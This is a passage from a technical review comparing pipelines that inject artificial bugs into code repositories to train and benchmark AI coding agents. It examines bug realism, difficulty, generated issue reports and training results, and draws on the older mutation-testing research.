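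| Average entropy of bug types | 2.06 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Usable patches that are unique | 88.3% | 61.7% |

An entropy of 2.06 bits is equivalent to about 4.2 equally common bug types per file, and 1.22 bits to about 2.3. SWE-at-Scale produced 4,192 unique patches, about 84 per file, so most must be variations on a few types of bug. They may still be useful for training, since the same type of mistake in a different function requires a different repair.

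The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LM Modify. In the test of success rates, LM Modify could edit only the functions or classes that the real fix changed, while SWE-at-Scale could edit anywhere in the file. If the same restriction applied in this comparison too, it would explain part of the gap.

In SWE-at-Scale, the entropy of bug types rose from 0.58 bits with 5 candidates per file to 2.06 bits with 200. Some of that rise is automatic, because a file with only two or three usable bugs can't contain many types. Most of the increase came in the first 100 candidates, though entropy was still rising slowly at 200.

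Variety also depends on *temperature*, which sets how random a model's word choices are. With ten candidates per file, variety measured as entropy rose from 0.53 bits at temperature 0 to 1.17 at 0.6, then fell to 0.71 at 1.0. The share of usable candidates fell from 69.0% to 23.4% between temperatures 0 and 1.0. Past a certain point, most of the extra variety that randomness adds comes from edits that don't make usable bugs.

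Drawing the training fixes from more projects, up to 100, made the bugs more varied, even though the total number of fixes stayed at 2,000.

### Breaking the contracts between modules

SWE-Hub produces several kinds of coding task, and its *Bug Agent* is meant to create bugs whose symptoms appear far from their cause. The agent looks for code that the tests run and that other parts of the program depend on. It then picks a plausible reason for changing that code, such as making it faster or simpler, and rewrites a block so that the change looks reasonable but violates an *implicit contract*. An implicit contract is an unstated assumption that one part of a program makes about another, for example that a list will arrive sorted. The change must then pass the same test filter as in SWE-smith.

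In the running example, `page_count` returns 0 for an empty list. Suppose the Bug Agent tidies up the function so that it always returns at least 1. All three of the function's tests still pass. But another module that uses it to list the address of every page on the website might now list a page that doesn't exist. The failing test would belong to that module, and an agent fixing the bug would have to trace it back to `page_count`. The Bug Agent can also make coordinated changes to several modules, where each change looks reasonable separately but the changes don't work together.

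Unlike FeatAdd, the Bug Agent still injects bugs deliberately and uses a supposed reason for the change to disguise them. Its stated filter checks only that some test fails, which doesn't guarantee that the failure is far from the edit. The Qianfan Team reports no yields, costs or experiments for the Bug Agent, so it is hard to say how well the method works.

The Bug Agent, FeatAdd and SWE-at-Scale all discard any bug that the existing tests miss, as SWE-smith does. The team suggests having a model write a new test whenever a plausible bug doesn't make any existing test fail. The new test would have to fail on the faulty code and pass on the original.

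### Re-creating an issue in another project

Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025) had already built a pipeline that writes new tests in *SWE-Mirror*. It takes a real issue from one project and re-creates it in a target project that already has a working container. This is possible because projects with similar functions often have similar problems. The pipeline searches GitHub for projects like the target and collects their merged pull requests with linked issues. A model then selects the pull requests that involve something the target also does.

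Another model summarises the issue without the original file names and error traces, which could lead later agents to look for files that don't exist in the target project. The summary covers what the code does, what it should do and what a user would notice. A "test agent" uses the summary to write tests that the target project's current code should pass, and a "mirror agent" edits the code to make those tests fail. Finally, a model writes a new report based on the original issue. The new tests stay hidden from the agent that attempts the repair.

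A mirrored bug doesn't have to fail any of the project's original tests, so it can go undetected by them, as organic bugs usually do. It can also involve several places in the code, because the prompt for the summary specifies problems that need changes across the codebase. The average Python repair changes 38.5 lines in three separate places. Some tasks start from a feature request, however, and in those the pipeline removes a feature instead of adding a bug.

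Wang and colleagues tested the method on 400 issues they selected by hand, 100 for each of four languages. It produced valid tasks for 68% of the Python issues, 52% for JavaScript, 36% for Go and 28% for Rust, or 46% overall. Many of the failures in Go and Rust were edits that prevented the project from compiling.

Three people then compared the 184 successful tasks with the original issues. A majority agreed on a rating for 177, and rated 156 of those (88.1%) as highly or moderately consistent. The pipeline therefore produced reasonably faithful copies of 156 of the 400 issues, or 39%, and the rate would probably be lower without the selection by hand.

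The full dataset has 60,671 tasks from just 40 projects, about 1,500 per project. Wang and colleagues sometimes made several tasks from one issue, keeping those that had different tests and changed different code. The dataset is therefore based on fewer distinct real problems than it has tasks.

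## Do injected bugs look like the ones developers make?

Many injected bugs look much like organic ones. Their patches are often similar in size to those for organic bugs, and engineers comparing the two don't consistently pick the real bug as the more likely one. But these comparisons have weaknesses, and most ignore a difference in how the bugs were selected. Pipelines usually keep only bugs that existing tests catch, while most organic bugs passed the tests that existed when they were introduced.

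### Patch size

Sonwane and colleagues compared the patches in samples of bugs from five sources. These included their own FeatAdd bugs, which an agent introduced unintentionally while adding features, and BugInstruct bugs, which the same agent planted on purpose.

| Average per task | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
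| Patch length (tokens) | 394 | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Net lines changed | 5.6 | 36.0 | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |

SWE-smith is close to SWE-bench Verified on all three measures. FeatAdd is by far the furthest away, with patches 11 times as long, even though Sonwane and colleagues consider its bugs the most natural.

Most of a FeatAdd patch, however, is the new feature and its documentation rather than the fault. LM Rewrite patches have a milder version of the same problem because they replace a whole function. *SWE-at-Scale* leaves LM Rewrite out of its comparison of patch sizes for this reason. Measuring the smallest correct repair would be fairer, but somebody would have to find that repair for each bug.

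A pipeline can also look realistic or unrealistic depending on which benchmark of real bugs it is compared with. SWE-bench Verified has unusually small patches, while the average patch in SWE-Bench Pro covers four files, about the same as FeatAdd. R2E-Gym's patches, which come from developers' commits, change more than twice as many files as those in SWE-bench Verified.

The net line counts for SWE-bench Verified describe patches that repair bugs, which tend to add code, like the two-line check in Django. The counts for the injected sets probably describe patches that create bugs. If so, an average repair adds about 6 lines in SWE-bench Verified and 3 in SWE-smith, but reversing a FeatAdd patch removes more than 400. An agent trained on FeatAdd's reference patches would mostly learn to delete code, though researchers normally train on an agent's own successful repairs instead.

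Similar sizes are weak evidence that injected bugs resemble real ones, because a pipeline's developers can adjust the sizes. Yang and colleagues point out that they could shift SWE-smith's distributions of lines, files and failing tests just by generating more combined bugs.

### Types of bug

Bugs of the same size can be different kinds of mistake. To compare types, Sonwane and colleagues pooled the bugs from all their datasets and used a language model to summarise each one. The model then repeatedly grouped the summaries and summarised each group until ten categories remained, such as logic errors, missing imports, stale shared data and mishandled edge cases. A model then read each bug's report and patch and assigned the bug to one category.

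SWE-smith had a disproportionate number of logic errors. FeatAdd's bugs were the most evenly spread across bug categories, and Sonwane and colleagues judged the spread similar to those of SWE-bench and R2E-Gym. Most BugInstruct bugs involved either stale shared data or accidental changes to an object that other code also uses.

The BugInstruct result may be due more to the prompt than to deliberate injection itself, since the prompt suggests exactly these kinds of faults. A different list of suggestions would presumably have produced a different distribution.

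Prompts don't always have much influence on the kinds of bugs a model writes. SWE-smith's LM Modify prompt suggests several kinds, but when Yang and colleagues checked some of the results by hand, most were simple assignment mistakes, such as storing two values under each other's names.

Some of the model's labels are also doubtful. Sonwane and colleagues include an example bug for nine of the ten categories, and two of these don't seem to fit. The example for accidental changes to shared objects is the Pygments test that failed because a colour scheme had become easier to read, and the one for files and other resources is about combining web addresses. If the labels are often wrong, two datasets could have similar distributions without containing similar bugs.

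*SWE-at-Scale* uses the same kind of labelling and describes its bugs as more balanced across types than those of earlier methods. That doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. If developers make many logic errors and few security mistakes, a realistic dataset should have the same proportions. The researchers also chose their training fixes partly to balance the types, so some of the balance is deliberate. It may still be useful for training, since a model might need more practice with a rare type of bug than it would get from a realistic dataset.

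### What engineers find plausible

*SWE-at-Scale* also includes a human evaluation, in which three software engineers, each with at least three years of experience, saw an injected bug next to a real one from SWE-bench Verified, with the report and patch for both. They chose the bug they would be more likely to encounter in real software development, and a majority vote determined the result.

The engineers chose the injected bug in 55.9% of pairs for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+, the variant that describes a bug in words before writing it. The best version of LM Rewrite reached 51.8%, and LM Modify did much worse.

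A perfect imitation should score about 50%, because the engineers would have no basis for choosing. A score well above 50% means that the injected bugs seemed more realistic than real ones. So the engineers were probably judging how well each bug fitted their idea of a typical bug, rather than detecting where it came from. That was a reasonable way to answer, since the question was about likelihood and real bugs can be very unusual. SWE-bench Verified has many specialised bugs, for instance in astronomy and symbolic mathematics software, that few engineers would expect to meet.

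A high score therefore shows that each bug is plausible, but not that the set is representative, because a pipeline could score well by producing only typical bugs. The engineers also read a report with each patch, and a clearly written report might make a bug seem more believable.

The smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. SWE-at-Scale produced usable bugs for about 363 of its 500 starting points. If the engineers judged one pair for each of these, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, larger than the gap between SWE-at-Scale and LM Rewrite. SWE-at-Scale+'s lead over LM Rewrite is harder to explain by chance.

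### Can a model tell which bug is real?

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, ran an experiment that comes closer to addressing the bugs' origin. Their benchmark measures whether an agent can write a test that exposes a known bug, using 1,300 bugs injected into six Java projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted bugs of ten types, then rewrote the surrounding code in one to ten steps without repairing them.

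To test whether these bugs looked artificial, the researchers matched 700 of them to historical bugs, each from the same project and with a similar edit size. They reversed the historical fixes where necessary, so that every patch turned working code into faulty code. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the bugs from the patches alone. Each model estimated the probability that a patch was injected, judging every patch individually three times. It also compared the patches in each pair twice, once in each order, and chose the more realistic one.

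| | GPT-5.6-Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single patches: correct about origin | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| Pairs: chose the historical patch | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| Pairs with added signs of artificial editing | 92.0% | 84.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Failing to clearly beat chance doesn't prove that two things are alike, so Qi and colleagues required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%. All the accuracies on the ordinary patches met this condition, though one additional statistic for Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowly missed it.

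The last row of the table is a check on the judges. For 100 pairs, the researchers added needless helper functions, redundant wrappers or odd comments to the injected patch. Both models usually detected these additions, so they can detect at least crude signs of artificial editing.

The models may still be poor at noticing subtler differences between the patches. When the researchers swapped the order of a pair, GPT-5.6-Terra chose the same patch 68% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64% of the time. Random choices would give 50%, so the models had some stable preferences, but these had little to do with which patch was real. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of patch apart might do better.

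The matching makes the test harder by removing differences in size and project, but it also limits what the experiment can show, because injected bugs can be unrealistic in those ways. The mix of bug types isn't natural either. Reversed or weakened conditions account for 688 of the benchmark's 1,300 bugs because the researchers wanted to study that type in detail. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that injected and historical bugs have the same overall distribution, and they suggest having developers assess the bugs as well.

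Together, the two experiments suggest that a good pipeline can produce individual patches that don't look fake. This is a real but fairly modest achievement, because many serious bugs look like ordinary code, which also limits code review.

### Estimated difficulty

Yang and colleagues tried to determine whether injected bugs are about as hard as real ones. They trained a version of Qwen 2.5 32B to predict how long a task would take an engineer, given the task's report and reference patch. The training data were human estimates for 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, collected during the selection of SWE-bench Verified. The model rates each task as easy (under 15 minutes), medium (15 minutes to an hour) or hard (over an hour), which count as 1, 5 and 9 points.

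On tasks held back from training, the model was right 75.3% of the time and never confused easy with hard. Always answering "medium" would have been right a little over half the time. Yang and colleagues then applied it to whole datasets, using a sample of 1,000 tasks for each SWE-smith method:

| Tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 19% | 61% | 19% | 5.01 |
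| SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 57% | 9% | 3.96 |
| LM Modify | 44% | 54% | 2% | 3.30 |
| Procedural | 37% | 60% | 2% | 3.60 |
| PR Mirror | 21% | 62% | 18% | 4.88 |
| LM Rewrite | 7% | 80% | 14% | 5.27 |
| Combine | 5% | 72% | 23% | 5.72 |

The main text of SWE-smith gives a range of 5.27 to 5.72 across the methods and calls this comparable to SWE-bench. That range covers only LM Rewrite and Combine, which together make up less than 30% of the dataset. The average across all methods, weighted by number of tasks, is about 4.1, close to SWE-bench Verified but well below the full SWE-bench.

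Datasets with similar average difficulty can also differ in spread. LM Rewrite's average is slightly higher than SWE-bench's, despite fewer hard tasks, because it has very few easy ones. PR Mirror's distribution is closest to SWE-bench's, as one would expect of a method that re-creates real changes.

These scores probably overstate the difficulty of some injected bugs. The model learned from real tasks, in which a long patch usually means a lot of work. In LM Rewrite, a long patch may correct only a one-line mistake, and in Combine it may consist of several easy repairs. But Yang and colleagues found that their teacher model solved fewer LM Rewrite and PR Mirror tasks than tasks from the simpler methods, so the ratings don't reflect length alone.

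### Bugs that the tests already catch

All these comparisons use bugs that a pipeline has already filtered, and the test filter itself makes injected bugs different from organic ones because it keeps bugs that make a test fail. When a developer's mistake makes a test fail, the developer usually notices and fixes it before anyone else sees the code. The mistakes that users later report are therefore mainly ones the tests missed.

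For example, a developer who accidentally deleted the `- 1` from the `page_count` function in the earlier sections would probably see a test fail within minutes.

Suppose a website reads the page size from a settings file as `10.0` instead of `10`. For 21 items, the function returns `3.0`, and code that loops over the pages crashes because Python's `range` doesn't accept decimals. The three existing tests still pass, since they use only whole numbers. A user reports the crash, and a developer fixes the bug and adds a fourth test. A benchmark like SWE-bench could include this bug, but the usual injection pipelines would have discarded it because no existing test failed.

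Even if every injected bug is a mistake that developers make, many may be mistakes that rarely reach users. *SWE-at-Scale* acknowledges part of this problem, which is that its method may discard realistic bugs when a project's tests are weak.

Injected bugs may also differ from real ones in how many tests they break. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real bugs in Java programs and found that 80% of the fixes came with exactly one test that exposed the bug. The median SWE-smith bug breaks six tests. The languages and projects differ, but a bug in thoroughly tested code would plausibly cause more tests to fail.

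Some pipelines have this problem less than others. PR Mirror puts old bugs back into a project that now includes the tests developers wrote for the fixes. Those bugs may well have got past the tests that existed when they were first introduced. SWE-Mirror avoids the problem by writing new tests.

Collections of organic bugs are filtered too. SWE-bench leaves out every fix that didn't come with a suitable test. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 pairs of program versions in which the later one appeared to fix a bug. They could compile 836 of them and reproduce the bug in 437. They then removed unrelated changes and discarded the cases where they couldn't do so, which left 357. The "real" bugs in such comparisons are therefore cleaner and easier to reproduce than the ones developers deal with every day. Organic bugs still differ from injected ones in that their tests were written in response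 to the bug, which is closer to what an agent will face in practice.

### The older debate about mutants

Researchers in software testing have argued about artificial bugs for decades. They call a program with one small, rule-based change a *mutant*, and the rules *mutation operators*. SWE-smith's procedural bugs are mutants. Researchers have traditionally used mutants to measure how good a test suite is. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails on the mutant but passes on the original program, and a test suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it kills.

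The mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) checked this with eight C programs. One was Space, a European Space Agency program of about 6,000 lines with 38 known real faults. The other seven were much smaller, and people had planted the faults in them by hand, trying to make each as realistic as possible.

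The researchers made mutants by changing constants, replacing operators, reversing conditions and deleting statements. For each program, they put together 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests and calculated two ratios for each suite S:

- mutant detection = mutants that S detects / all mutants that at least one available test detects
- fault detection = faults that S detects / all known faults

In the program Space, the mutants were about as easy to detect as the real faults, while the faults planted by hand were harder to detect. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants can give trustworthy results in testing experiments, but Space is their only source of evidence on real faults.

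People who tried to invent realistic bugs by hand made them too subtle, at least for the test suites used. The same could easily happen in current pipelines that ask a model for a bug that is hard to find, as BugInstruct does.

Just and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 230,000 mutants of five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They tested whether real faults are *coupled* to mutants, meaning that a test that exposes the fault also kills mutants. For each real fault, they took a test suite that missed it and made a copy with one added or strengthened test that caught it. If the copy killed more mutants than the original, the fault was coupled to the additional mutants.

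Mutants were coupled to 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% weren't coupled to mutants at all, which Just and colleagues consider an inherent limitation of the method. They also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and found that suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real faults. This correlation was stronger than the one for statement coverage, a common measure of how much of a program's code the tests run.

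Coupling doesn't require mutants to look like real faults. In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) examined bug fixes from a large sample of projects in four programming languages. A typical fix changed three or four tokens and seldom matched any standard mutation operator. This is compatible with Just and colleagues' findings, because a test can catch two quite different mistakes in the same piece of code.

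A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023), compared 32,002 mutants, generated by 31 operators, with 144 real faults. It used a stricter scale that accounts for how many tests fail and why. About 51% of the faults were strongly coupled to at least one mutant, meaning they had a close counterpart, but only 9.9% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault.

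### Why this doesn't settle the question for repair

That asymmetry matters more for training and testing coding agents than for judging test suites. Someone judging a test suite needs a mutant near each real fault, and the irrelevant mutants mostly add work and noise. An agent, by contrast, is trained on whichever bugs the pipeline produces. If SWE-smith's procedural bugs are like the mutants in the 2023 study, most of the bugs in an agent's training, or in a benchmark made the same way, would have no close real counterpart.

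Coupling also concerns only whether a test detects a fault, and repairing a fault takes much more than detecting it. Suppose a test checks that a website with 20 items has two pages. It would fail if someone deleted the `- 1` in `page_count`, or if a change elsewhere made the website count a deleted item, so that `page_count` received 21 instead of 20. These faults are interchangeable for judging the test. An agent can repair the first by restoring the `- 1` in the function that gave the wrong answer, but to repair the second it has to realise that `page_count` works correctly and then find out which items the website should count.

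Just and colleagues mention that researchers also use mutants to test tools for locating faults, which is closer to repair. They say this assumes that a tool that finds mutated code will also find real faults, but their experiments only measured detection. The BugLab results in the section on SWE-smith are a reason for caution, because the best repair model did far worse on organic bugs than on randomly injected ones.

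Practice on unrealistic bugs may still build useful habits, so these findings don't rule out injected bugs as training material. A bug that engineers can't tell from a real one may also teach an agent nothing new. Resemblance is a reason to expect results on injected bugs to carry over to real issues, but only experiments with agents can show whether they do.

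## Does a generated bug report change what the agent does?

An agent starts from a bug report, but no user has reported an injected bug, so a model has to write the report. The model has usually seen exactly what broke, whereas a user who reports an organic bug has generally seen only the symptoms.

Replacing a real GitHub issue with a generated one seems to make little difference. However, agents do noticeably worse on the short repair requests that people type into coding tools.

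### How a pipeline writes a report

In SWE-smith, the model that writes the bug report receives the edit that created the bug, the code of one randomly chosen fail-to-pass test and the output of the failing tests. It also receives a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as a style example. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to copy the example's length, formatting and irrelevant chatter, and to explain how to reproduce the bug without revealing the cause or mentioning which test failed.

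In the `page_count` bug from the earlier sections, the edit deletes the `- 1`. Someone browsing the website would see an empty third page after a list of 20 items. A generated report would probably describe `page_count(20, 10)` returning 3 instead of 2, because the test checks that value. The report follows the rules because it doesn't mention the deleted `- 1`, but it names the faulty function, which saves the agent most of the search.

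Real reports can do this too, because a programmer who uses a library calls its functions directly and can often name the one that isn't working correctly. Jain and colleagues also found that people often include failing tests and error traces in their issues.

The style examples complicate the evaluation, because Yang and colleagues later score their student models on SWE-bench Verified. The examples reveal no solutions, but the models train on reports that imitate the benchmark's. The imitation is imperfect, as Sonwane and colleagues measured an average of 312 tokens for SWE-smith's reports and 448 for those in SWE-bench Verified.

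Other pipelines generate reports differently. *SWE-at-Scale* uses two style examples, and in its experiments no model attempts a task whose report it wrote, in case models have an advantage with their own writing. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), a model writes the report together with a technical plan for the bug before any code changes, so the report could describe symptoms that the finished bug doesn't have. The prompt also forbids including code that reproduces the bug, whereas SWE-smith's prompt asks for it.

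### Four reports for the same bugs

Yang and colleagues tested how much the report matters on 600 PR Mirror tasks, which re-create the code from before a real pull request. Some of these pull requests have a linked GitHub issue, so the original text is available for comparison. The researchers gave the same bugs four kinds of report:

- a fixed template, filled in with details such as the faulty file or a failing test
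- the code and output of one fail-to-pass test
- a model-written report
- the original issue

The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted all 600 tasks with each kind of bug report. For each kind, the researchers then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 259 successful trajectories, and they tested the four models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Report | Tasks the teacher solved | Student's resolve rate |
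|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 259 (43%) | 6.4% (± 1.5) |
| Test code and output | 390 (65%) | 7.3% (± 1.9) |
| Model-written | 328 (55%) | 7.7% (± 1.5) |
| Original issue | 319 (53%) | 7.8% (± 1.8) |

An appendix to the paper swaps the teacher's figures for the last two rows, but they are close enough that this hardly matters.

Yang and colleagues conclude that generated reports are comparable to real ones for training. The students' scores are weak evidence for this, since the best and worst differ by only about 7 tasks out of 500. The paper doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard errors, the 95% range for the difference between original and model-written reports is roughly −4.5 to +4.7 percentage points. If they are already 95% margins, the range is about −2.2 to +2.4, and either kind of report could still be almost a third better than the other. Both calculations treat the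 scores as independent, but the students attempted the same tasks, so the real uncertainty may be a little smaller. The scores also don't show that the templates are worse.

The teacher's results are more informative. With identical code, its success rate ranged from 43% to 65% depending on the report, far more variation than chance would explain. The number of tasks it solved with model-written reports differed from the number with original reports by only 9 in 600. A generated report therefore makes a task about as hard as the original issue does, at least for this teacher and these bugs.

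The templates' poor result is surprising, because about 70% of them name the faulty file and 30% name the faulty function. The original issues led to more successes, although users seldom know where the fault is. Telling the agent where to look apparently doesn't make up for a missing description of what the program should do.

Jain and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 400 trajectories from each source. A model trained on real issues resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on generated reports resolved 27.8%, a difference of one task. These scores are high enough for a large effect to show up, but the sampling error on the difference is still around 5 or 6 points. Some of the generated tasks also have generated tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the report text. Later work already relies on results like these; *SWE-Next* (2026), for example, cites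 SWE-smith's experiment to justify generating its own task descriptions.

### Learning to skip a step

The students' behavior differed much more than their scores. The student trained on model-written reports tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 127 for the one trained on test code. The prompt told both to write a script reproducing the error before editing anything.

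This is probably because a teacher that starts with a failing test doesn't need to write a script that shows the bug, so its trajectories rarely include that step. The student learns to skip it, even on real issues that come without a test. Self-play SWE-RL, a training method covered in a later section, also describes bugs to the agent through tests instead of text, so the same thing could happen there.

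The student trained on tests scored 0.4 points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the skipped step, but the difference is well within the error and may be due to chance.

Evidence from stronger models also suggests that skipping test-writing may not matter much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and resolved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The researchers then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new tests. The new prompts changed whether the agent wrote any new tests in 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks resolved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and the change wasn't statistically significant for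 any model.

This evidence isn't quite conclusive for the small Qwen student, which may need to reproduce a fault that a stronger model might work out by reading the code. Chen and colleagues also counted only files with names typical of tests, so they would have missed a script called `reproduce.py`.

The teacher's successful trajectories contained 379 different actions with template bug reports, 31% fewer than the 550 with model-written reports. Part of this difference may be because there were fewer successful trajectories with templates. Still, a student trained on less varied actions presumably has less to learn from.

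### Separating the symptom from the cause

SWE-smith tells the model not to explain the bug's cause in its report but doesn't check whether the report complies. SWE-Hub uses a filter to reject reports that break its rules. Its Issue Agent writes reports for bugs that the Bug Agent creates, whose symptoms are meant to appear far from the faulty code. Each report must describe the expected and observed behaviour and give steps to reproduce the problem. It must not identify the changed file or function as the cause, suggest a fix or explain the fault in terms of the code.

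The Issue Agent also varies the supposed author. Some reports are brief user complaints, some are structured reports like those a maintainer might write, and others are mostly error logs. Where possible, the Issue Agent adds a small program that demonstrates the bug, and the pipeline runs it to check that it works.

How well a filter can hide a bug's location depends on the bug. In the earlier example where `page_count` returns 1 for an empty list, a report can describe the address of the nonexistent page without naming the function at fault. With the deleted `- 1`, the failing test calls `page_count` directly. A demonstration based on that test has to call it too, so a filter can hide the location only by removing the demonstration. Producing less revealing reports may therefore require different bugs, or at least tests that reach the faulty code indirectly.

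*SWE-Hub* does not measure the effect of the filter or the different authors. A direct test would give agents the same bugs with filtered and unfiltered reports, and compare how often they find the faulty file and how many steps they take.

### What people type into coding tools

All these pipelines use GitHub issues as their model of a real bug report, but people who use coding agents often write much less. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. 88% of the developers' requests contained only a description of the problem or desired feature and, at most, some incidental details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

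The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the typed requests, leaving the code and tests unchanged. An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench*, had also turned issues into user-style requests, but it changed several features of the text at once. Kim and colleagues had a model sort each description's sentences by kind of information so they could remove one kind at a time.

The average resolve rate of seven models fell by 6.4 points. It fell by 9.1 points on the 192 bug fixes, where DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, dropped from 59.4% to 49.0%. The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. The experiment didn't include the strongest current models, which may be better at filling in what a user leaves out.

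The researchers tested four of the models on further versions of the bug-fix tasks to find out which information matters. Rewriting a complete report in casual language made no difference on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and the incidental information together lowered the resolve rate by 1.8 points. Removing the description of the correct behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points.

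The `page_count` example from the section on SWE-smith shows why that description is valuable. In one faulty version, a page size of zero causes a `ZeroDivisionError`. A user might write "crashes when page size is 0, please fix". An agent could reasonably return zero pages, put everything on one page or raise a clearer error, but the test accepts only a `ValueError`. So some of the 8 points probably come from sensible repairs that the tests reject, rather than from failing to find the bug.

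A model that writes a bug report from the failing test can include the expected result, such as a `ValueError`. Generated reports can therefore describe the expected behavior in more detail than most requests users type, and than some real issues. The task might be unfair without that detail, but an agent trained only on such reports gets little practice at working out what a user wants.

### How much of the gap is in the text?

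In SWE-smith, replacing the original issues with generated reports on the 600 PR Mirror tasks changed the teacher model's success rate by less than 2 points. In larger samples that used only generated reports, the same model solved 56% of PR Mirror tasks and 75% of procedural ones, a difference of 19 points. This rough comparison suggests that, if PR Mirror is a fair stand-in for organic bugs, most of the gap in difficulty between procedural and organic bugs comes from the code rather than the report.

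The text could still account for some of those 19 points. The comparison can be made only on tasks that have an original issue. About 30% of the PR Mirror tasks have one, and the other kinds of injected bug have none. Procedural bugs usually affect a single function that a test may call directly, so their reports may reveal more than those for PR Mirror bugs. These figures also measure how hard the tasks are for a teacher, not how much a student learns from them.

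GitHub issues also differ from the requests users type to coding agents. This is a separate problem, and it affects SWE-bench as much as any set of injected bugs. It may be easier to fix with injected bugs, since a pipeline can generate a one-line request as easily as a full issue. Writing tests that accept every reasonable interpretation of that line would be harder.

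## Does training on a fixed set of injected bugs help with real issues?

Training on injected bugs makes small open models much better at repairing real bugs. It is less clear whether this works as well as training on organic bugs. In most direct comparisons, the results differ by a few tasks out of 500, and the larger gaps have other possible explanations, such as the number of projects or the choice of teacher model.

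### The first large result

In 2025, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts to fix 8,686 of the SWE-smith bugs. It succeeded in 6,457 of the attempts (36%). The researchers kept at most three successful trajectories per bug, leaving 5,016, because too many solutions to easy tasks made the fine-tuned model worse. They then fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct 32B on these trajectories.

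The student's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, the highest of any open model at the time. It resolved 167 more of the 500 tasks than before, a gain far too large to be due to chance. None of the training bugs came from the benchmark's projects.

Open models have since scored much higher than that. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three models of about the same size with scores of 59% to 64%. By October 2026, *SWE-at-Scale* was reporting 91.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 94.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 97.0% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These may be larger models, though, and memorised fixes may account for part of such high scores.

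Some scores from 2025 are probably a little too high for another reason. Until September of that year, the benchmark's containers could include later commits, so an agent could look up the fix in the project's Git history. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one of their 32B models resolved 57.6% of the tasks with that history available and 52.6% without it, a difference of 25 tasks. Most of the score differences between models trained on different kinds of bug are smaller than that, so scores from different papers are a poor guide to which kinds are best for training.

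### Equal numbers of trajectories

A fairer test is to train the same model on the same number of trajectories from each kind of bug. It makes sense to hold the number of trajectories equal because they cost more than the bugs. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a SWE-smith trajectory at about 52 cents, several times what most of the bugs cost.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training a 32B model on 500 trajectories from a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The model resolved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about 8 points more than Pan and colleagues reached with a similar number of trajectories on real issues from SWE-Gym. Its score was also 0.7 points higher than the one Jain and colleagues reached with R2E-Gym, whose faulty code comes from developers' commits.

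The lead over R2E-Gym is only three or four tasks. The lead over SWE-Gym is too large to be luck, but the SWE-Gym student used a different scaffold and trained on tasks from only 11 projects. Training on injected bugs therefore worked at least as well here as training on organic ones, though the type of bug may have had little to do with the result.

Yang and colleagues also compared four of their own methods. They took 1,000 bugs from each, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 507 successful trajectories per method:

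| Training bugs | Tasks the teacher solved | Student's resolve rate | Tasks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify (a model breaks a function on purpose) | 802 | 5.7% (± 1.5) | 29 |
| Procedural (rules alter the code) | 745 | 8.6% (± 1.8) | 43 |
| LM Rewrite (a model rewrites a function from its description) | 507 | 8.8% (± 1.7) | 44 |
| PR Mirror (a model undoes an old pull request) | 557 | 9.2% (± 1.7) | 46 |

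Training on PR Mirror bugs, which are the closest to organic ones, gave the highest score, but by only three tasks over bugs that a rule can generate for free. Only LM Modify was clearly behind, and even that gap is borderline. With 500 tasks and scores this low, a 3.5-point difference would occur by chance about one time in 25.

The test also has little power to show that realism matters. A student model that fails more than 90% of the time is probably failing for basic reasons, and more realistic bugs may only help a model that no longer fails for those reasons.

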